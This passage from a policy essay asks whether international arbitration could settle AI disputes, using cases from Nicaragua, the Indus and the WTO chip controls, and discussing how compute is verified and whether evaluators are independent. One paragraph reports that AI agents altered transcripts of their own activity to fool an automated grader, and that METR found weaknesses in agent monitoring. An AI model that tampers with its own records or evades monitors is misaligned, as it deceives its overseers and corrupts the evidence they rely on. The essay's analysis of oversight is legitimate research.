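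Losing sides seem to carry out awards more often when refusing would wreck a wider bargain they still value. Israel wanted to keep its peace with Egypt, and Iran wanted its frozen money back. Ethiopia had a wider bargain too, but it had already received the main benefit. Governments that want an award to last could therefore spread a deal's benefits over the years after the award and make each instalment depend on compliance. For an AI agreement, the benefit might be regular access to computing power or safety research results.

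The effect of outside guarantors is harder to isolate. The United States supported the Taba arbitration, but Egypt and Israel also had a peace treaty and little at stake, either of which might have been enough to secure compliance. The United Nations sent peacekeepers to the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea but would not impose serious consequences for refusing the award. A guarantor's promise has little effect if the guarantor has other reasons to stay friendly with the losing side.

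Researchers could separate these conditions by looking at when losers changed their minds. If guarantors matter most, losers should begin to comply soon after an outsider threatens to cut aid, and some should stop complying when the outsider loses interest. If the wider bargain matters most, compliance should weaken as the remaining benefits run out, even if the guarantor stays involved. For deposits, the best test would compare awards that the deposited money could cover with similar awards that exceeded it. If losers paid the covered part and resisted the rest, the deposit would explain their compliance. Abiy's reversal in 2018 shows how difficult it can be to separate the conditions, because the offer of Gulf money came at about the same time as a new government with a new enemy.

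## Will powerful states accept a binding decision on security?

The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling against it, and China and India rejected rulings made against them in 2016 and 2026. Each government thought its security was at stake, and no outsider could have forced it to comply. Sceptics see these cases as proof that binding decisions don't work on security questions. An optimist can reply that none of the three had agreed to submit the particular dispute it lost, so arbitration has not been fairly tested on security.

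### The United States after Nicaragua

In the early 1980s the United States armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in April 1984, relying mainly on both countries' general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The US government knew the case was coming, and three days before Nicaragua filed, it announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American countries. But in 1946 the United States had promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance, and the Court held it to that promise. On 18 January 1985 the United States said it would take no further part in the case, according to the Court's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*.

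The Reagan administration argued that Nicaragua itself had never validly accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and that a war still in progress was a matter for the Security Council and regional diplomacy. It had evidence that Nicaragua was sending arms to rebels in El Salvador, but said it could not show the evidence to the judges, two of whom came from Warsaw Pact countries, without exposing intelligence sources.

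In June 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of collective self-defence and held that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. By twelve votes to three, the Court also found that the American attacks and trade embargo had broken the two countries' 1956 friendship treaty. It ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation, which the Court would set if the two governments could not agree on it.

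In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in Nicaragua v. United States, but the judgment did not stop the contra war. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the contras two days before the ruling, and the money went out that autumn. The United States vetoed two Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply.

Congress ended military aid to the contras in 1988, but the Iran-Contra scandal and a Central American peace plan probably influenced that decision more than the Court did. Nicaragua's voters removed the left-wing government in 1990. The new government wanted American aid and dropped the claim for compensation in 1991, so the United States never paid.

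The case also changed what the United States would agree to. In October 1985 it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's top lawyer, called that acceptance a noble but unsuccessful experiment. The United States would still go to the Court when both sides agreed to submit a case or a treaty required it, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Less than three years later, Sofaer was trying to settle the dispute over Taba. His government still accepted binding decisions, but it wanted to choose which disputes they covered.

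### China after the South China Sea award

In 2012, China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 200 kilometres off the Philippines. The Philippines began an arbitration the following January under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China appointed no arbitrator and did not appear.

In a December 2014 position paper, China explained why it rejected the arbitration the Philippines had brought over the South China Sea. It said the real dispute was about who owned the islands and reefs, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not cover. It argued that even if the case was about a sea boundary, China had exempted such disputes from arbitration in 2006, as the Convention allowed. It also said the two governments had already agreed to settle their differences by negotiation.

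The tribunal treated the paper as an objection to its jurisdiction and rejected most of it. Its award of July 2016 still avoided the two subjects that China had named, by not deciding who owned any island and not drawing any boundary. It held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that China had violated the Philippines' rights in the waters off the Philippine coast. The tribunal also declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine ships at Second Thomas Shoal, because China had exempted military activities too. That exemption, which resembles the older vital-interests reservation, kept the most dangerous part of the conflict out of the case.

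China's foreign ministry called the award "null and void", and China kept arming the artificial islands it had built. China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, but only after a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had set the award aside to improve relations. Webb quotes him calling it a "piece of paper". The fishermen therefore got some of what the tribunal had said they were entitled to, but through a political bargain that China could end at any time. In 2023 the Philippine coastguard found a 300-metre floating barrier at the shoal and cut it. Two Chinese ships collided there in August 2025 while chasing a Philippine vessel, and a month later China declared part of the shoal a nature reserve.

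The award has helped the Philippines in other ways. Duterte's successor went back to relying on the award, and in 2020 the United States aligned its position on China's claims with it. This gave China's neighbours a clearer argument and more allies, but the consequences of refusing the award were not serious enough to change what China did at sea.

### India and the Indus

India's refusal is harder for an optimist to explain, because India had agreed to arbitration in the treaty itself and had already gone through it once. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, brokered by the World Bank, gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers before they reach Pakistan, but only within strict design limits (Arab News, *Arbitration court says India must uphold water-sharing treaty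 with Pakistan*). Engineering questions go to a neutral expert, and other disputes go to a court of arbitration, a panel formed for the case.

In 2010 Pakistan challenged an Indian hydroelectric plant on the Kishenganga river, and India took part in the arbitration. The seven arbitrators decided in 2013 that India could divert the river but must always leave at least nine cubic metres of water per second flowing towards Pakistan. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Court of Arbitration Renders its Final Award in the First Arbitration* (2013), they thought the environment alone would justify twelve, but chose nine to protect India's right to generate power. They calculated that this would cut the plant's yearly output by only 5.7 percent. Business Standard's *Hague court rules on Kishenganga river* called the ruling a relief for India, which opened the plant in 2018. The award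 did bind a strong state in a dispute with its main rival, but India lost little by complying.

A disagreement over who should hear the case delayed the second arbitration. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration on the design of India's plants. Six weeks later India asked for a neutral expert on largely the same questions. The World Bank, which has a role in both kinds of appointment, paused them for almost six years and then let both go ahead in 2022. India says the treaty does not allow two proceedings on the same issues, and it has never appeared before the new court of arbitration. The court's five arbitrators unanimously rejected India's objections in July 2023.

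In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in the part of Kashmir that India governs. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any link. The day after the attack, India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. A court of arbitration was already hearing a case under the treaty. In June it ruled that a government cannot take away a tribunal's powers on its own once a case has begun, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025). India's foreign ministry answered that the court had "no existence in the eye of law", as JURIST's *India rejects arbitration court authority over water disputes with Pakistan* (2025) reported.

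The arbitrators carried on without India. In April 2026 they held a three-day hearing on whether the treaty was still in force. India did not reply to the invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). In May the arbitrators ruled on how much water India's plants may store for short periods. This matters to Pakistan because storage gives India some control over when the water arrives. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India must base the figure on how a plant will really operate and may not invent a pattern of use to inflate it.

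The arbitrators ruled on 31 August that the treaty remains fully in force, because it gives neither side the right to suspend or end it alone. With India absent, they examined the reasons it had given in public, including sovereignty, terrorism, armed conflict, population growth and climate change, and found none sufficient (The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*). India also complains that Pakistan ignored its requests to renegotiate. The arbitrators held that Pakistan had no duty to renegotiate, and found signs in the two governments' letters that it had been willing to talk, according to Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive*.

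The arbitrators also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels at the Ratle dam until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which they expect in July 2027 (Latif 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). The Indian Express reports that the expert's work was discontinued after India's announcement, but because the arbitrators still expect a decision, the work is presumably continuing without India. India's foreign ministry said the court's pronouncements "will have no effect on India's actions" on its projects (IANS 2026), and on 20 November its spokesman said there was "absolutely no change" in India's position (Republic World, *‘Absolutely No Change’*).

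India's actions have been milder than its rhetoric. According to The Indian Express' *River sharing can't ignore bilateral ties*, the flow of water into Pakistan is largely unchanged, but India has moved ahead with projects that the treaty would have delayed until India had dealt with any Pakistani objections. Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, judges that India is still years from being able to store or divert water on a large scale. Pakistan therefore probably still gets its water because India has not yet built the dams, and the award has had little to do with it. The height to which India builds the dam at Ratle will be a better test of compliance than the current flow of water.

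India's environment minister told a climate conference in November that cooperation over rivers cannot be "divorced from the broader environment in which countries engage". This resembles Morgenthau's distinction between disputes and tensions. The arbitrators could rule on a dam's design, but India had stopped cooperating because of an unrelated attack.

### How arms-control treaties avoid arbitration

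Governments that negotiate arms-control treaties usually foresee this problem and leave arbitrators out. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about the treaty that limited their missile defences and the agreement that froze their missile launchers. Each government sent a commissioner and a team of advisers, who met in private at least twice a year, with no neutral member and no vote. If they could not agree, neither government had to accept the other's position.

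The Commission handled small problems quite well. The Soviet Union objected that American shelters over missile silos made the silos harder to count by satellite, and the Americans changed the shelters. The Americans complained that the Soviets seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against missiles, and the tests stopped.

A bigger complaint took six years to resolve. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The missile-defence treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty only in 1989, when Gorbachev wanted better relations and new arms agreements. That year the Soviets also agreed to dismantle it. A similar commission discussed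 the missile that led the United States to leave another treaty in 2019, but Russia never admitted a violation. An arbitrator could have ruled quickly on the radar's location, but it is much less likely that the Soviet Union would have obeyed the ruling in 1983.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and which several drafts of AI treaties have used as a model, has stronger machinery but still no compulsory judge. Three of its articles divide up the work:

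- Under Article IX, a member that suspects another can demand an explanation within ten days, through the Executive Council of 41 member states. It can also demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in the other's territory. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours.
- Under Article XII, the conference of all members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures against it, and refer grave cases to the United Nations.
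- Under Article XIV, members settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They can go to the International Court of Justice only if both agree.

In practice, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decide whether one of them has broken it. In 2020, investigators from the Convention's organisation concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Syria denied it. In April 2021 the conference of members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The decision did not require Syria's consent, and Russia, which had protected Syria in the Security Council, could not veto it. But losing voting rights is a mild penalty for a government that has gassed its own people. The members would also find it harder to assemble a majority against a country like the United States or China. And no state has ever used its right to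 demand a short-notice inspection, perhaps because each fears that others would do the same in return.

### The Iran deal's automatic sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make a penalty certain without asking anyone neutral to order it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift sanctions. A complaint could go through these steps:

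1. A commission of all the parties had 15 days to settle the complaint.
2. If it failed, the foreign ministers had another 15 days.
3. Alongside or instead of the ministers, a three-member advisory board could give an opinion within 15 days. Each side of the dispute named one member and the third was independent. The opinion bound nobody.
4. The commission had five days to consider the opinion.
5. If the complaining party was still dissatisfied, and thought the breach was significant, it could notify the UN Security Council.
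6. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old UN sanctions came back.

Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but in the last step any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution needed to keep them lifted. Diplomats call this mechanism snapback. It works like the deposits that can support an award, because the parties agree on the penalty for a breach before anyone commits one. However, the complaining government judges its own complaint, and Iran could respond only by abandoning its side of the deal.

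The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback two years later. Most of the Council replied that a country that had left the deal could not use snapback. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They cited Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which was far above the limit. Iran said it had cut back its compliance only because the Americans had left and the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised trade.

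On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The parties had never convened the advisory board. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, arguing that the Europeans had skipped required steps. Iran reduced its cooperation with nuclear inspectors.

Snapback worked as its designers intended, since no government friendly to Iran could block it, but it did not restore the limits on enrichment. An impartial finding of a breach might have made it harder for Russia and China to call the procedure unlawful, although their interests would have been the same. Governments that copy the idea for AI could let a panel decide whether a breach has occurred and make the penalty automatic if it finds one.

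### Trade, chips and the security exception

The World Trade Organization has come closer than any arms-control body to judging security measures. Its members cannot block a panel from hearing a complaint, but one of its founding agreements, the GATT, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must also relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during a war or other emergency in international relations.

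For decades governments mostly avoided asking who decides whether the security exception applies. The United States says that each member decides for itself. A panel disagreed in a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, and that a government then has wide freedom to choose its response. Russia, like the United States, had denied that the panel could review its measures, but it won on the facts, and neither side appealed.

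The United States lost on the same point in December 2022. It had defended tariffs on steel and aluminium as a security measure, and panels held that a glut of steel on the world market was not the kind of emergency the rules require. The US government said it would not let the WTO second-guess its security decisions, and kept the tariffs. It then appealed to the Appellate Body, which still had no members. A ruling under appeal is not binding, so as long as the body has no members, the losing state can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing. WTO members have jointly proposed filling the vacancies, but by 2025 the United States had rejected the proposal more than 80 times.

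World Trade Organization members that joined the substitute system of appeal arbitration still have binding decisions in disputes with one another. The United States has not joined. In July 2025 the system's arbitrators ruled for the European Union in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped owners of high-technology patents from suing abroad. They gave China 90 days to comply. China had agreed to the system in advance, and the case was about money and patents.

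The closest thing to an AI dispute between great powers before a tribunal is the WTO complaint DS615. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, saying that they would help China modernise its armed forces. China filed the complaint that December. It argued that the controls discriminated against it, broke the ban on export restrictions, and defined national security too broadly. The United States agreed to hold talks but said that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve issues of national security.

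A complaining member can ask for a panel after 60 days of talks, but China had not done so by the end of 2025. It had little to gain, because the United States could have left a defeat unresolved by appealing it. China might also have lost, since chips for military supercomputers fit the security exception's heading on military supplies better than steel fits its heading on emergencies. And other members could have used a ruling that narrowed the exception against China's own controls on rare earths and other minerals.

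The two governments have bargained over chips directly instead. In the autumn of 2025 China paused new limits on rare-earth exports, and the United States paused a rule extending its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The United States was evidently willing to trade away part of a restriction that it had told the WTO no outsider could judge. So it could compromise despite the high stakes, but it wanted to decide the terms itself.

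### Refusals with and without consent

States have tried arbitration on security with consent, but general promises made years in advance have a poor record once a powerful government feels threatened. The United States, China and India had each agreed to some form of binding decision long before the case they rejected, and India had taken part in an earlier case. Russia had joined the Genocide Convention, which provides for cases at the International Court of Justice. Yet when the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, a Russian spokesman said that there was no consent, as Webb reports.

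Consent to a ruling on one particular dispute has a somewhat better record, though there are few cases. In 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour and killed a photographer. New Zealand jailed two of the agents, and France put pressure on New Zealand's exports. The two governments then asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling, which he gave in July 1986, days after the Nicaragua judgment. As he required, France apologised and paid 7 million dollars, and New Zealand handed over the two agents to spend three years on a French military base in the Pacific. France took both home early, and an arbitral tribunal later held that it had broken its obligations. A nuclear power had let an outsider rule on a secret operation and had obeyed most of the ruling. But the operation was over, France had admitted it, and the likely terms were fairly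 clear beforehand.

Britain and Albania also agreed to submit their dispute to the International Court of Justice after mines off the Albanian coast killed 44 British sailors in 1946. The court found Albania responsible and ordered it to pay about 844,000 pounds. It also held that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping its waters for mines without permission, but it imposed no penalty on Britain. Albania refused to pay, and the two states did not reach a settlement until 1992, so consent to the case did not ensure compliance even from a weak state.

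A state doesn't always have to consent to the particular case either. Nigeria objected when Cameroon, a much weaker neighbour, took it to the Court over the Bakassi peninsula, where Nigeria had troops. Nigeria lost in 2002 and at first refused to leave. Webb describes how the UN Secretary-General's office mediated and a joint commission planned the handover, and Nigeria agreed in 2006 to withdraw. The mediators gave it time and a way to leave without humiliation, neither of which a judgment can provide by itself.

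These cases fit the bargaining view better than a rule that security is beyond the reach of law. France and Nigeria could accept what they were required to do, while India would have had to give up its main means of pressure on Pakistan during a conflict. But the better record with specific consent may also be a selection effect, since states choose which disputes to submit. There is no case in which two great powers asked a tribunal whether one of them could keep developing a military technology and promised beforehand to obey. The United States and the Soviet Union could have tried this during decades of arms control, but they preferred to discuss their disputes privately, without an arbitrator.

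## Can a tribunal find the facts in time and stay neutral?

A tribunal could fail two AI developers even if both were willing to arbitrate and able to accept losing. It might decide after the disputed model was obsolete, never see the evidence it needed, or lose one side's trust during the case.

### AMD against Intel

The chip makers AMD and Intel spent more than seven years in arbitration over a processor that was out of date by the end. In February 1982 they signed a ten-year agreement to share designs. Intel needed a "second source" for its new 8086 processor, meaning another company licensed to make the same chip. AMD wanted to be sure it could also make later chips in the family. Each company could earn the right to make the other's products by offering its own, with a formula valuing them by size and complexity. AMD thought this made them partners, but Intel regarded the contract as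 "little more than an armed truce", according to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (1994).

In 1984 Intel decided to be the only maker of its next big processor, the 80386. It stopped accepting AMD's products to keep AMD from earning the rights to the chip, and hid the decision so that AMD would not ally with a competitor. In April 1987 AMD asked a court to order arbitration. The arbitrator, retired judge J. Barton Phelps, held 355 days of hearings over four and a half years.

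Phelps found that Intel had acted in bad faith, though the contract did not require Intel to accept the AMD products that would have earned AMD rights to the 80386. He also blamed AMD, which had guessed by mid-1985 what Intel was doing but did not demand arbitration then, and did not start reverse-engineering the 80386 as soon as the chip became available in July 1986. In February 1992 he awarded AMD $15 million of the $2.2 billion it wanted, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. He also gave AMD a permanent, royalty-free licence to any Intel technology in AMD's version of the chip, which had been released eleven months earlier.

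Intel asked the courts to strike out the licence. A trial court refused, an appeal court agreed with Intel, and in December 1994 the state's Supreme Court restored the licence by four votes to three. It held that an arbitrator's remedy stands if it has a rational connection to the contract and the breach, unless the parties have set narrower limits. By then Intel was selling the Pentium, two generations after the disputed chip. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Suffers New Setback in Latest Court Decision on Arbitration Case* (1994) predicted that the ruling would have little effect on the processor market.

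The licence still had some value, because it stopped Intel from suing AMD over a chip AMD was selling. Phelps had called AMD's actual losses immeasurable, and an arbitrator would find it just as hard to put a price on a lost lead in AI. Two developers could let the arbitrator order something other than money, such as access to a model. Under the California ruling, though, their agreement should list anything they do not want the arbitrator to give away.

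### Faster procedures

Few arbitrations take that long. *Why arbitration may be best route to resolve global AI IP disputes* (Kappos, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) gives median durations of 11.7 to 22 months for leading centres such as those in Singapore, London and Paris. The commercial lawsuits it uses for comparison took a median of 987 days (about 32 months) to reach trial. Singapore's centre also has a fast track that can finish a case within six months.

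AI models change faster than arbitrations finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists in its *Updates* a review about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and a pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic, which developed both, also released versions 4.7 and 4.8. That is roughly one new version every two months, so an arbitration of typical length would end five to ten versions after the one that caused the complaint. A final award would mostly be useful for questions that still matter after a model is replaced, such as compensation or what a clause means for the future.

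For anything more urgent, the parties would need an emergency arbitrator, who can give temporary orders before the full tribunal exists. The Singapore centre can appoint one within 24 hours. The arbitrator could order a developer to suspend a training run or preserve its records, but would have to decide on little evidence.

Thin evidence may be enough if a mistaken order does much less damage than a missed violation. Suppose a one-month pause would cost an innocent developer 50 million dollars, while letting a forbidden run continue would cost its rivals 200 million. If p is the probability that the run is forbidden, refusing a pause has an expected cost of 200p, and ordering one has an expected cost of 50(1 − p). The arbitrator should order the pause when

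200p > 50(1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 20 percent. The accuser could deposit 50 million dollars to compensate the developer if the accusation turned out to be wrong. Otherwise rivals would have an incentive to accuse each other just to gain a month.

The order works only if the parties obey it, and states have complied with the International Court of Justice's temporary orders much less often than with its final judgments. A developer a few weeks from finishing a model might also risk ignoring an order. Developers could save time by appointing a standing panel when they sign their agreement, with members who include engineers already familiar with how each company trains its models. Draft AI treaties set deadlines for handling complaints to limit delay.

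### Evidence about chips and training runs

Suppose one government accuses another of exceeding a treaty's limit on the size of training runs. The arbitrators would need to know where the accused government's AI chips were and what they were computing. If the dispute were about what a model can do, they would also have to make sure the model they tested was the one in use.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) looked for verification methods that could work even against a government trying hard to cheat.

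| Question | Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Governments must let foreign inspectors into data centres |
| Where are the chips? | Each chip proves its rough location by how quickly it answers several servers | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the location |
| What are they computing? | Inspectors re-run some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust | Both sides must trust the same data centre with their secrets |
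| What are they computing? | Slow connections between groups of chips let them answer users but not train a large model together | Someone must check the connections on site |
| What are they computing? | A secure processor next to each chip saves snapshots of its memory | The simplest version might take up to two years to design and test |
| Is this the right model? | A sealed part of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved | Current chips may not withstand an attack by a state |

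Whistleblowers and staff interviews could help answer all of these questions. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement fairly soon if they had the political will. Most of the technical methods need years of research first, but physical inspections can often be used instead.

Inspectors wouldn't have to account for every calculation. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a treaty forbids training runs of more than 1 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 are too few for a violation that month. But two such data centres, or one over two months, would have 1.4 million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Arbitrators might need several months of records, including some from fairly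 small data centres.

A random sample can expose false records. If 20 of 1,000 declared computing jobs are false and inspectors re-run a random 100 of the 1,000, they have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one false job. Finding one would be strong evidence against the government that declared it, but a clean sample would not prove the government innocent.

Tribunals can also draw conclusions from indirect evidence. In Britain's case against Albania, nobody could show who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania must have known about them because it had watched its coast so closely. The Court thought it fair to rely on inference when one country controls the place where the evidence is. But when Britain refused to hand over some naval orders, the Court did not count the refusal against Britain. The parties to an AI agreement could agree in advance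 that anyone who refuses an inspection loses on the question the inspection would have answered.

### Showing secrets to an outsider

Outside evaluators have often seen too little to serve as good witnesses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that they frequently get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best assessments do not draw extensively on non-public information, whereas auditors in older industries do. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

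Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the design could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR keeps the team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, and sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026).

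This problem would be worse for a tribunal deciding between two developers, because each developer's rival would be a party to the case. A secured facility like the one IBM and Fujitsu used would keep the records from the rival, but the loser could not challenge evidence it never saw. It might then escape enforcement, as Avco did, by showing that it had no proper chance to present its case. Companies in trade-secret lawsuits often avoid this problem by letting the other side's outside lawyers and experts see the documents on condition that they do not show them to their client.

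Evaluators also need some privacy from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without it, evaluators and their results are hard to trust. A developer that knew a tribunal's tests beforehand could train its model to pass them.

A company can also mislead a tribunal unintentionally if its AI systems have altered the records it hands over. METR employees found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and METR warned in October that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. In an OpenAI test in July, agents altered transcripts of their own activity to try to fool an automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Developers that expect to arbitrate should therefore copy their logs, as they are made, to a store that neither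 they nor their models can change.

### The phone calls in the Croatia–Slovenia case

Croatia and Slovenia have disagreed about their border since they left Yugoslavia in 1991. The most important part of the dispute was the Bay of Piran, because Slovenia wanted a guaranteed route from there to the high seas. Slovenia, already in the European Union, held up Croatia's application to join until the two governments signed an arbitration agreement in November 2009. Each government appointed one of the five arbitrators, and together they chose the other three from a list the European Commission provided.

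In July 2015, a year after the hearings, newspapers published recordings of phone calls between Jernej Sekolec, the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed, and Simona Drenik, an official who represented Slovenia in the case. Sekolec had told her about the arbitrators' secret discussions, and the two had talked about arguments he could use to influence his colleagues. Both resigned, and so did the arbitrator Croatia had appointed. Croatia's parliament voted unanimously to leave the arbitration.

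The tribunal carried on with two new members, from Norway and Switzerland. In June 2016 it held that Slovenia had broken the agreement, but that Croatia had no right to end it, because the new tribunal could still decide the case fairly. It also found that two documents Sekolec had passed to other members contained nothing not already in the record. A year later it awarded Slovenia most of the bay and a route to the high seas. Croatia refused to recognise the award, and Slovenia sued in the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2020 that it had no jurisdiction.

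Croatia might have refused anyway, because it had joined the EU in 2013 and so, like Ethiopia, already had the main benefit of the deal when it lost. But the calls gave it a much better excuse, and replacing the arbitrators did not remove it. The calls also show that somebody was listening to the arbitrators' phones, which would be a serious risk for a tribunal that held secrets about AI training.

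The parties could prevent this kind of scandal by choosing every arbitrator jointly or letting an institution choose. But each side would then give up an arbitrator likely to understand its position, and a suspicious government may not agree to that.

### Who pays the evaluators

A tribunal in an AI dispute would probably get much of its evidence from the organisations that already test models, so their independence matters too. People argued fiercely about that independence after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that developers let evaluators such as METR work inside their companies.

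METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

The American Conservative claims that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's published donor list does not include Coefficient Giving under either name, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without the names of their contributors.

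In a viral post, the writer Kevin Bass went further and claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help to fund METR through Coefficient Giving and a foundation called Good Ventures. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* collected some of the replies but did not check the claim. Moskovitz said that a foundation holds all the shares, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' latest tax filing does not mention Anthropic by name. So far, nobody has shown that money from Anthropic shares reaches METR, or ruled it out.

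The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars. The American Conservative's account is therefore misleading when it says that Anthropic is paying Accenture a billion dollars over five years to evaluate its models. The conflict of interest is still real, because Anthropic says it will fund Accenture's work directly, and its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include financial independence.

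More than 100 AI researchers set a minimum standard for evaluators in a letter published on the day of the Accenture announcement. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition because it also works with Anthropic to sell services based on Anthropic's models.

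METR is more independent of AI companies in its funding than in its personal connections. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds similar links across a group of twelve evaluation organisations. The paper applies a test from METR's policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Arbitrators use much the same test to decide whether they have to step down.

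The terms of METR's access give its independence some protection. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can only require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. METR's reports of weaknesses in the companies' monitoring also suggest it is willing to embarrass them. But Anthropic chose METR and, as Gyges points out, could withdraw its access.

These critics mostly ask whether evaluators are independent of the AI industry. In an arbitration between Anthropic and OpenAI, each company would worry more that the evaluator was closer to the other. METR could be neutral between the two and still be too close to both for the public to trust it. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier AI companies to pay into a common fund for assessments. This would help in a dispute between two of those companies because evaluators would depend less on either one, but the industry would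 still be paying. If the question was whether both companies had put the public at risk, the money should come from outside the industry.

### AI as arbitrator

An AI model could read the whole case file in minutes and would have no personal ties to either company. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) already offers binding awards that an AI system helps produce and a human validates. It introduced the service in late 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. It can also simulate the likely decision before anyone files a claim.

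But different AI models can decide the same case differently. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 disputes between customers and a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The experimenters work for Kleros, which sells a system that sends such disputes to randomly chosen human jurors. They gave two AI models the same instructions and rules the jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' result.

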